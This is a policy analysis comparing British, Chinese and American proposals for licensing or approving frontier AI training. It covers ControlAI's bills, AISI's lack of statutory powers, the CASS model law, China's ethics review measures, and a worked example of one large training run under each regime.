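*A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024 by ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, that can break out of their environment, or whose abilities nobody can reliably bound in advance. National regulators would license other advanced models and limit compute to restrain their general capabilities. The third prohibition might leave regulators with few frontier models to license, because forecasts of particular capabilities are still unreliable.

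A ControlAI policy brief for legislators in any country describes three licences. The first is for developers of the most powerful models. An applicant would have to present plans for reducing risk that match the commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits that each company set for itself. A licence would make that promise enforceable, though the regulator would still have to decide whether a company's limits were strict enough.

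The second licence covers cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. This threshold is a thousandth of the one for computing clusters in President Biden's executive order. About 100 modern AI chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would reach it. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 chips of roughly that speed, about 54 times the threshold.

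A data centre exactly at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take

10^26 ÷ 10^17 = 10^9 seconds

or about 32 years, to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. No such centre could train a frontier model alone. The low threshold makes more sense as a defence against a company that splits a run among many sites, or as a way to find smaller runs that better algorithms have made dangerous. The price is that many universities and ordinary businesses would need a licence.

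Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need the third licence, particularly if they enhance the model's capabilities, although some would get automatic approval. This licence would cover later training, which approval of the initial run alone would miss. The regulator would have to define "enhancement" carefully. Otherwise it would receive too many applications, as might have happened under the "new features" rule in the Center for AI Policy's model bill.

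ControlAI's brief for Britain proposes making AISI the regulator, under what was then the science department, with authority to enforce safety standards. According to the brief, the government had already promised to make AISI a statutory body. But a statute can protect an institute's existence and independence without letting it give orders to companies, and Kyle's promise of "a statutory footing" did not include a power to refuse licences.

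### From licences to a ban

ControlAI says it has lobbied Parliament since November 2024 and briefed over 150 members and the Prime Minister's office. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 lawmakers backed its campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security. That is unusually strong support for a new cause, though it amounts to less than a tenth of the two Houses. Backing the campaign does not mean supporting licences. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which a member could sign while opposing any requirement for permission to train.

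The group's two legislative texts do not centre on licences either. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". In September, members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Ross Kelly, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, 2026).

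The government may already have part of this power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities when serious harm is happening or about to happen. Those regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The amendment would be clearer and probably faster to use. Neither power would apply to a model running in Virginia or Texas, or involve any review before the emergency.

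Sobel was due to present a second bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September 2026, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. ControlAI drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, it would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and begin work on an international agreement. The restrictions on precursors could be licences, but the main instrument is a ban, as in the Sanders–Casar bill. The government does not support the bill, and such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI as 'toolkit' developed to support AI projects*.

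Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses. Six days after the date set for his bill, the committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which deals with discrimination, privacy and remedies for people harmed by AI. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants an AI law covering the whole supply chain and a new oversight body "with teeth". Such a body could have stronger powers than Lord Holmes's Authority, but strong powers to enforce the law after a breach would not by themselves let it refuse permission beforehand.

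### A skilled tester without legal powers

The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, and have found dangerous abilities. In late 2026 they reported that two OpenAI systems had completed the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. But no law requires a company to let AISI test a model, respond to its findings, or delay a release or training run because of them.

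The institute also depends on goodwill from abroad. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with a statutory right to see the models would still have needed the companies' cooperation in practice, but it could have demanded access instead of requesting it.

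The most authoritative case for new powers is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The MPs praise the institute's work but note that it "is not a regulator". They argue that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They list ten gaps in British law, including powers to access models, controls on training and internal use, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment.

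The committee's summary describes a power to halt deployment. Training comes under a separate heading, along with internal use and containment. The MPs also want the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable, so they do not appear to want AISI to become a licensing authority that decides alone. Their five broad approaches include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention, but no general licence.

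In the newsletter post *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oli Ritchie argues that the government should now deliver the binding rules Labour promised in 2024. He thinks the promise relied heavily on forecasts of what AI might later do, and that those abilities have now arrived. A guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI objects that AISI's model evaluations are only voluntary, but its proposed remedy is a prohibition on superintelligence.

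### Whether the tester should become the regulator

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, supports a narrow law on frontier AI but opposes making AISI the regulator. It would make AISI legally independent and have it develop tests, promote international standards and support outside assessors. It argues that the power to punish companies would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. This concern has some merit, because an engineer is more likely to describe a model's faults to someone who cannot use the conversation to block a product.

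Separating testing from licensing would preserve much of that trust. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch examines crashes and makes safety recommendations, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. The investigators still have legal power to enter sites and demand evidence. AISI could have a similar right to test models, while ministers or a separate regulator decided how to act on the results. That would fill the gaps in access without making the institute's scientists responsible for stopping a company. But companies might still become more guarded once they knew AISI's findings could lead to a refused licence.

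Narayan used a different precedent in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said that early laws to protect children in factories failed because the state could not enforce them, so Parliament created an inspectorate of four people in 1833. He concluded that expert institutions matter as well as laws. The 1833 Act also let the inspectors enter mills, make rules and impose penalties. AISI has none of those powers, although it has more than a hundred technical experts, so the history supports giving it powers more strongly than he acknowledged.

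The government's main objection is that Britain could lose access to the best models if it regulates AI. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law in a BBC interview on 6 December. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, which he thought would be counter-productive (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Constantin adds, citing The Guardian, that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created.

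There is some evidence on the commercial part of this risk. Elle Smith, who opposes new British powers over AI firms, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union (Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, so the four-point difference gives a rough idea of how many more releases such a law might delay or prevent. The estimate is rough because other European rules on data and competition also cause delays, and because the EU's law does not require a licence to train. Britain is also a much smaller market than the EU, so a company could give it up more easily.

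Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is too strong. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers. California can enforce its law easily because several of the largest developers are based there, and the EU has a market that few companies would abandon. Britain has neither advantage to the same degree. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, answers that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

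He is right, but a rule about sales controls the release of models rather than their training. A British training licence would apply most directly to runs in British data centres, and Google could move those abroad. Parliament could also require sellers to show that they had trained their models under adequate safeguards, much as medicines regulators inspect foreign factories. But a company that did not want to comply could still finish its model and use it in its home country. A rule for sellers would also do little about open models from China, which anyone can download. These limits support a British power to block releases, or at least to demand access, considerably more than they support a British board to approve training.

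### Government legislation in late 2026

Narayan wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only government legislation that has begun to address frontier developers, and it mainly sets security rules for services such as energy, health and water.

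On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as finding out how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing more of them, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. In Smith's more alarming reading, the new clause gives ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse.

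Both may be right, since a clause with a modest purpose can confer wide powers. On Smith's reading, though, the bill would cover a developer as a critical supplier only if an important service used its model, as an energy company might. A model still in training, with no outside customers, would not meet that condition, so even on this broad reading the bill would not require approval for training. This limit may also explain how the government could seek power to require some tests while Reynolds opposed compulsory testing before every release.

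The bill had not become law by 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He called this a "dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The danger he described arises during development, the stage that training approval would cover. He offered companies evaluation by AISI and asked them to be open about risks, but he did not propose training approval.

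Burnham wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its proposed principles include human control, prompt reporting of incidents, and independent expert checks on how developers manage risk. The government has put this agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). G20 declarations are not binding, so countries would still need national laws before a regulator could refuse a company permission to train or release a model.

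## Proposals for AI licensing and ethics review in China

China already requires companies to clear a generative AI service with the authorities before releasing it to the public, which neither British nor US federal law requires. Some AI research in China also falls under the same ethics rules as human gene editing. But no Chinese rule clearly requires a licence to train a frontier model. Academics have proposed such a licence in draft laws that have no legal force.

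### The Model Law of August 2023

In mid-2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards an AI law. That August a team led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published a complete draft for legislators to consult. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), which the research group Concordia AI organised, contains the full text in English and Chinese.

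The CASS draft would put a National AI Office in charge of AI "development and management". The office would therefore both promote and license the industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did for American nuclear power. Mingli Shi, one of five experts in Webster and Zhou's *Forum* (2023), thought the office was meant to avoid "nine dragons governing water", a Chinese expression for several agencies claiming authority over the same subject. Shi warned that the office would fail unless it had its own powers to investigate and enforce and existing agencies gave up some of theirs.

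The office would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a permit. Anything not on the list would only need filing, a form of registration. When deciding what to list, the office would consider a system's importance to the economy and society, and the harm that could result if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, stole or illegally used it. This wording closely follows the test for classifying data in China's Data Security Law of 2021. It covers a model that is stolen or used by a criminal, but it fits poorly with a model that escapes its developer's control without any attacker.

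The draft sets no compute threshold and names no capabilities, so it is unclear whether the list would include frontier models. Shi thought a long or vague list could hold back the technology the draft was meant to encourage. The office would have to publish the list six months before the law took effect, so companies would at least get some warning.

### A permit to develop as well as to sell

A company would need a permit before "research and development or provision" of anything on the list. The draft's definition of a developer includes those who train and optimise models, so a company would need the permit before training a model, even if it never released the result. Few other proposals cover training so clearly. The list consists of "products and services", and a general-purpose model in training may be neither. But the draft's definition of AI includes models, so the office could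 probably list them.

Most of the conditions for a permit concern the company, as in a developer licence. The applicant must be a Chinese legal entity with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must have specialists in safety and quality control, a working ethics review system, emergency plans, and suitable premises and funds. However, each permit would have a fixed scope and duration, and a company would have to apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new users changed the risk. Frontier models are meant to improve on earlier ones, so a developer might need a new permit for almost every major training run.

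The applicant would also submit a safety assessment, but unlike the Center for AI Policy's model bill, the draft does not require a capability forecast or a plan for stopping the training run. Chinese officials might therefore learn very little about the run, even though they would learn a lot about the company.

The office would have 10 working days after accepting an application to check it and 45 days after accepting it to decide, with one possible extension of 10 days. The longest wait would apparently be 55 days, close to the 60 that the Center's bill aimed for. The office would give written reasons for a refusal. The draft has no rule for a missed deadline, but it forbids listed work without a permit, so the company would have to keep waiting. Projects that might affect national security would also need a security review, whose outcome would be final.

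A company that operated without a permit would have to stop and could be fined up to 4% of its revenue for the previous year. That would be a heavy penalty for Alibaba, but a new laboratory with no revenue would owe nothing. The penalty clause also mistakenly refers to the article that lets the public ask the office for explanations, instead of the one that requires the permit.

For anything not on the list, the provider would file with the office after launching the service, within 10 working days. A developer that offered no service would not have to file, but every developer of a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) would have to set up a supervisory body, made up mainly of outsiders, to oversee its research. Another of the five experts, Qiheng Chen, welcomed the special duties for these developers but regretted that the draft did not treat open-source models differently,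 since open-source developers may be researchers who lack the resources for ongoing compliance work.

### Two later versions and a rival draft

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), drafted by Zhou Hui's group, keeps the negative list and still combines permits with registration. Its main additions concern open-source AI and intellectual property, as Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported. By then the drafters included government advisers and came from 20 academies and universities, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

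The third version, from June 2025, has the same basic structure. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, describes new protection for whistleblowers, tax incentives for small companies, ethics review throughout a system's life, and a "safe harbor" that limits the liability of generative AI providers. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* reports that this version would also clarify when developers may train open-source foundation models on other people's work. So the drafters have mostly made changes that help developers, while keeping the permit requirement.

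In March 2024, a second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The draft devotes 18 articles to promoting AI. One would let developers train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if this does not unreasonably harm the owner. Another would let officials hand a computing centre to a different operator if serious risks arose there. That power could affect a training run, but its stated purpose is to keep the centre operating.

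The Zhang draft places its strictest duties on "critical AI", which includes systems used in critical infrastructure, systems that greatly affect people's lives, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above certain thresholds for computing power, size or use. The last group describes frontier models much more directly than the CASS criteria do, although officials would still have to set the thresholds. Instead of the permit used in the CASS draft, the Zhang draft relies on continuing duties to manage and assess risk. Developers of critical AI would therefore work under closer supervision but would not need approval before starting.

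Both leaders took part in the symposium *人工智能法* (杨, 张 and colleagues, 2024), whose editors noted that scholars largely agreed on the need for an AI law but still disputed its aims, structure and specific rules. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) described China's approach as a series of quick, targeted responses to problems that had begun to cause "tangible social concerns". This is a fair description of the rules in force, but the approach is a poor way to govern training because a regulator that waits for social concerns will act after the model exists.

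### Filing before a public launch

China's rules on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the cyberspace authorities. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that earlier rules impose similar duties on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

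According to *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024), the filing lets regulators see which AI services are on the market and step in if necessary. But providers of public chatbots generally wait until the authorities accept the filing before they launch, so the procedure works much like release approval.

The tests come from a technical document of February 2024, which the law firm Morrison Foerster summarises as covering the training data, the model, the provider's safeguards and the assessment itself. A national standard replaced it in November 2025 and kept much the same approach. Under the 2024 document, assessors:

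- check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, of which at least 96% must be acceptable
- put at least 1,000 questions to the model from a bank of 2,000 or more, and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable
- confirm that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones

The questions cover 31 risks, including subversion, ethnic hatred, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. These percentages make sense for offensive or politically forbidden text, where each failure does limited harm, but they would be far too lenient for questions about weapons. A model could answer 100 of 1,000 questions unacceptably and still pass, and one of those answers might be enough for an attacker.

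The filing influences training indirectly. A company that used a bad data source may have to remove it and retrain the model, so it has a strong reason to check its data beforehand. But the company does not have to show officials its plan for a training run, and it can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing.

The authorities enforce the rules on public services. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the July digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That month, seven generative AI services that run on phones completed their filings.

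### One ethics system for genes and algorithms

Chinese ethics review applies earlier because it covers research and development. It grew out of medicine and the life sciences. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, and investigators later found that he had used forged ethics papers. From 2019 the government issued a series of policies on research ethics, including a plan for a national ethics commission. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023) describes these policies as mostly general guidance, with few procedures for organisations to follow.

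Ten government and academic bodies set out the review procedures in the science and technology ethics review measures, which they issued in 2023 and which took effect on 1 December that year. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) translates them in full. The measures apply to companies as well as universities, regardless of who funds the research, so they avoid the main gap in American rules tied to federal grants.

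An organisation that works on life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics, law and the relevant science, and some must come from outside the organisation. A researcher whose project may pose ethical risks must apply to the committee before starting. At least five members must attend the review, and two thirds of those present must approve the project. They consider whether the work has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits. For algorithms, they also consider fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability.

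The committee should normally decide within 30 days. It must check approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them. Two members can deal with minimal-risk projects, and emergency reviews should take no more than 72 hours. A researcher can appeal against a refusal, but only to the same committee.

Seven kinds of research need a second review by experts whom the government brings together:

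- creating new species that could significantly affect human health, values or the environment
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos and developing them further in an animal's womb
- basic research that alters the genes of human eggs, sperm or early embryos
- clinical studies of brain implants for neurological and mental illness
- systems that merge people with computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
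- algorithmic models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social awareness
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

After its own committee approves a listed project, the organisation applies to a provincial authority or the relevant ministry. That body appoints a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the organisation's committee. Two thirds of the panel must agree, and the applicant should get an answer within 30 days. Together the two reviews should take about two months. The organisation's committee then makes the formal decision based on the panel's opinion. However, anyone who carries out listed work without passing both stages can be punished, so the panel's refusal is effectively binding.

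Read literally, the sixth item would cover the "research and development" of most large language models, so a company would need approval from its own committee and a government panel before training one. That would come close to training approval with no compute threshold, and on paper it is stronger than anything in force in Britain or the United States. However, an exemption weakens it considerably by letting a listed project skip the panel if another approval procedure already makes compliance with ethical requirements a condition.

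### The AI measures of 2026

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft of separate ethics measures for AI. The final text is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, according to the copy in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *清风物语* (2026). The ministry and nine other bodies published it in early April. The measures are a "trial" regulation but already bind companies.

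The new measures keep the local committee, the government panel and both 30-day limits. Their list for expert review repeats only the last three items on the 2023 list, almost word for word. They also let specialised service centres review projects for organisations without a suitable committee. The two texts differ in several other ways, and they are available in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

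| | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a committee | Organisations with the necessary means | Organisations whose AI research touches on sensitive areas, as in the 2023 measures |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from the expected application |
| Service centres | No rule against reviewing the same project twice | May not conduct both the first and the second review of a project |
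| Laws named for penalties | The science and technology progress law | The same, plus the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws |

Most of these changes make the system stricter, but the one on risk assessment weakens it for dangerous research. A company that expects customers to use its model for programming could now describe the risks of that use and leave out hacking or pathogen design. Its committee could still ask about them, since the application must also include plans for preventing potential ethical risks, but the committee would have to think to ask.

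The exemption from expert review is also more specific than in 2023. It now names generative AI, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, provided that their filing or approval procedure includes ethical requirements. MIIT's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption avoids duplication, but it means the government examines a service when it is almost ready to launch, whereas the expert panel would have considered the plan before development began.

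A model that a company never intends to release would not go through the filing, so in principle it should not qualify for the exemption. But the developer could argue that the model does not belong on the list at all, because a model nobody outside the company uses cannot mobilise public opinion. If that argument were accepted, only the company's own committee would review the model.

Geopolitechs calls the process "quasi-administrative" and compares it to the continuing regulation of medicines and medical research. The term fits the panel better than the committee, because most of the committee's members may work for the company whose project they are judging. The measures direct organisations to protect the committee's independence but do not require a majority of outsiders. The CASS draft does require one for the body that would supervise foundation models.

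The ministry chose to test the system in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) reports that the pilot would start on 1 June and last six months, so it should have finished at the end of November. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the pilot's tasks included setting up committees and service centres, refining provincial rules and turning the experience into technical standards. These tasks suggest that many organisations were still building their review systems when the measures took effect.

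### Medical ethics more than biosecurity

China's 2023 measures govern both gene-editing laboratories and AI companies, with the same kind of committee, voting rules and second review for listed work. They are the closest working link between the review of biological research and the review of AI research in the three countries. Sara Jordan's design for American AI committees remained a proposal.

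However, the AI rules borrow mainly medical ethics from biology. Their standards protect patients, volunteers, personal data and laboratory animals, and the listed experiments raise questions about altering human beings and creating new forms of life. The list does not include making a virus more transmissible. China regulates dangerous pathogens mainly through separate laws on biosecurity and laboratory safety, which the AI rules did not adopt. The nearest American equivalent is therefore a hospital ethics board, which protects the people in a study, rather than the federal reviews of enhanced pathogens.

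The AI items show similar priorities. Xinhua's report on the pilot named two risks, algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. The item on public opinion could protect citizens from manipulation, but it also protects the state's control over public debate. No item mentions weapons design, self-replication or automated AI research. The item on autonomous systems seems to have been written for uses such as self-driving cars, though it might cover a hacking agent because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

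A laboratory planning a large hacking test like the one OpenAI ran in July 2026 might still have to apply to its committee, since the measures cover any AI research that may pose ethical risks to public order. But the person running the project would first have to recognise the risk and apply, much as American funders had to under the 2017 pathogen framework. A Chinese AI committee must include experts in AI, ethics and law, but it need not include anyone from cybersecurity or biosecurity.

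If a project on the expert-review list is approved, the organisation must register it with a national platform and report on it every year. The measures do not require anyone to publish refusals, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strict the committees are in practice.

The system could nevertheless become a board that reviews dangerous AI experiments more easily than anything in the American bills. The two ministries responsible for the list can change it without a new law. They could add research on self-replication or any training run above 10^26 operations, and the committees, panels and deadlines would already exist. But they would also have to narrow the exemption for generative AI and appoint panel members who understand weapons and computer security. Nothing in the ministry's explanation suggests that it plans to do this.

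### No official AI law yet

China's national legislature, the National People's Congress, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. No official draft had appeared by about August 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on the law, Merits & Tree reported. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 directs the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision. It gives later regulations a firmer legal basis but does not require permits.

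The academic drafts may influence the eventual law, but much of their text may be dropped if the legislature takes years to pass it. CASS scholars drafted a privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request. The legislature did not pass a privacy law until 2021, and by then technology had changed so much that little of the scholars' text survived.

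## How the proposals compare on powers, triggers, staff and biological precedents

In China, an ethics committee can reject an AI project before it begins. Most American bills since 2023 would not let anyone block a training run in advance. Proposals to create that power come mainly from academics and campaign groups.

| Proposal | What is approved | Trigger | Who decides | Power to refuse | Staffing | Precedent named |
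|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | The developer, perhaps only for release | "Sophisticated" models and high-risk uses | New oversight body | Implied, without stated grounds | Conflict-of-interest rules only | None |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Nothing; testing is compulsory | 10^26 operations | Energy Secretary | None after testing | Existing department, no new money | None |
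| Belfield, 2024 | Each training run | Rising compute threshold | National regulator | Before training | Not specified | Nuclear power; biology and rockets in passing |
| S. 5616, 2024 | Release | 10^26 operations, type of model, US users | Under Secretary of Commerce | Release only | Up to 50 special hires, at least 8 lent staff | Foreign investment review, in the earlier framework |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Chips, training, weights, release | 10^24 to register; capability for permits | Three AI Judges | Before training and later | Extra pay, funded partly by fees | None |
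| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Training and release | 10^26 operations | Board of experts and officials | Before training and later | Board size not specified | Aircraft and drug approval |
| Jordan, 2019 | Research projects | Risk group | Local and federal committees | Local committees, before work starts | At least 7 people per local committee | Biosafety committees |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Nothing in advance | 10^26 operations and company size | Commerce Secretary | Emergency orders | Licensed private verifiers | None |
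| Sanders–Casar, 2026 | The developer and release, perhaps each plan | 10^25 operations or a banned trait | New department | Before training and later | Advisory Board of unstated size | Nuclear weapons law, for penalties |
| ControlAI | Developers, data centres, applications | Compute thresholds | National regulator | Before training | The UK institute's staff, in the British version | Companies' Seoul commitments |
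| CASS draft, 2023 | Development or supply of listed AI | Negative list | National AI Office | Before development | Not specified | None |
| China's ethics measures, in force | Research projects | Sensitive research; a list for second review | Local committee, then a government panel | Before work starts | At least 7 members, then at least 5 experts | Medical and life-science ethics |

Of the bills in Congress, only the Sanders–Casar bill would clearly let the government stop a company from starting a large training run. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored the companies' own practices became law. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires this. New York's RAISE Act lost its requirement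 for outside evaluations before the governor signed it, but Illinois kept a similar requirement in its law.

The 10^26 threshold is popular, but the European Union uses 10^25 and also lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. An American law could copy that power to designate models, which would let a regulator deal with a small, dangerous model without lowering the threshold for everyone.

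The proposals cover staffing in the least detail. Of the American AI bills compared here, only S. 5616 gives staff numbers for the reviewing office, and it does not estimate how many reviews the office would do.

### One training run under each regime

Suppose a company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and will use the finished model internally for six months before releasing it. This is a realistic size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. On 50,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, the run would take

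3 × 10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 174 days. If training starts at month 0, it ends around month 6, and the release comes around month 12. Assume that each regime is in force where the company works, and that the company meets the FRONTIER Act's size tests.

| Regime | Who must know before training | Who could refuse | First binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | The oversight body, through company registration | The same body | When it licenses the company, possibly as late as month 12 |
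| S. 2938 | Perhaps the Energy Secretary, on request | Nobody, if the company takes part | None on the model's safety |
| Belfield, third step | The regulator | The regulator | Before month 0 |
| Romney framework | The overseer | The overseer, at release | About month 12 |
| S. 5616 | Nobody, about this run | The Under Secretary, at release | Within 90 days of an accepted release notice, if there is a review |
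| Center for AI Policy | The agency | Three AI Judges | Before month 0, with a target of 60 days |
| *Certified Safe* | The agency | The Board | Before month 0, with no deadline |
| Jordan | The local committee, perhaps the federal one | The local committee | Before month 0, unless the work is in the lowest risk group |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department, about the company but not the run | The Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | None without an emergency |
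| Sanders–Casar | The new department | The department, after the pause | The pause itself, then a charter before month 0 |
| ControlAI | The regulator | The regulator | Before month 0 |
| CASS draft | The National AI Office, if the model is listed | The same office | Before month 0, within about 55 days |
| China's present rules | The company's ethics committee, if the project poses ethical risks | The committee, then officials at public launch | Before month 0 for the committee; about month 12 for officials, if the project is exempt from the panel |

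Under present US federal law and British law, the company would not have to tell anyone about the run. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and a company planning 3 × 10^26 operations would know this before it started. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the company does not need the Commission's permission to begin. The Act ties most of these duties to placing a model on the European market, so it is uncertain how far they apply during six months of purely internal use.

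The regimes differ more in how they treat the six months of internal use than in how they treat the size of the run. Where officials decide only on release, the company's engineers could spend half a year using the model to build its successor before anyone could refuse its release. The FRONTIER Act falls in between because, read literally, it would give the Secretary emergency power once the run passed 10^26 operations, around day 58.

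A faster computer would leave regulators much less time. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, built for Anthropic by Amazon in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10^15 operations per second per chip and the same efficiency, it could finish the run in about 12 days. A 60-day review would take five times as long as the training, so a company would have a strong reason to complain about the delay. But if the regulator waited until training had started, it would have almost no time to act, and a checkpoint rule like Salvador's would require decisions within hours.

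International proposals differ even more on how to treat this run. Of the four in *How to Catch a GPU* that give figures, two would ban it. The other two, including Miotti's plan for ControlAI, would license or monitor it. However, *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Miotti's plan also bans computing speeds above 10^19 operations per second. The 50,000 chips have a combined theoretical speed of 5 × 10^19, so the company would have to use a smaller cluster. Even at full theoretical speed, the largest cluster allowed would take 347 days to finish the run.

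### How many applications a board would receive

There is no complete public count of large training runs. Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, but the newest are from about mid-2025. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Another 22 models might be above 10^25.

Forecasts are more useful for planning a regulator's work. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. That implies about 20 new models in 2026 and an average of 68 a year over the following three years. The conservative and aggressive scenarios give totals of about 10 and 80 by 2027, so even the near-term workload could be several times smaller or larger than the median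 implies.

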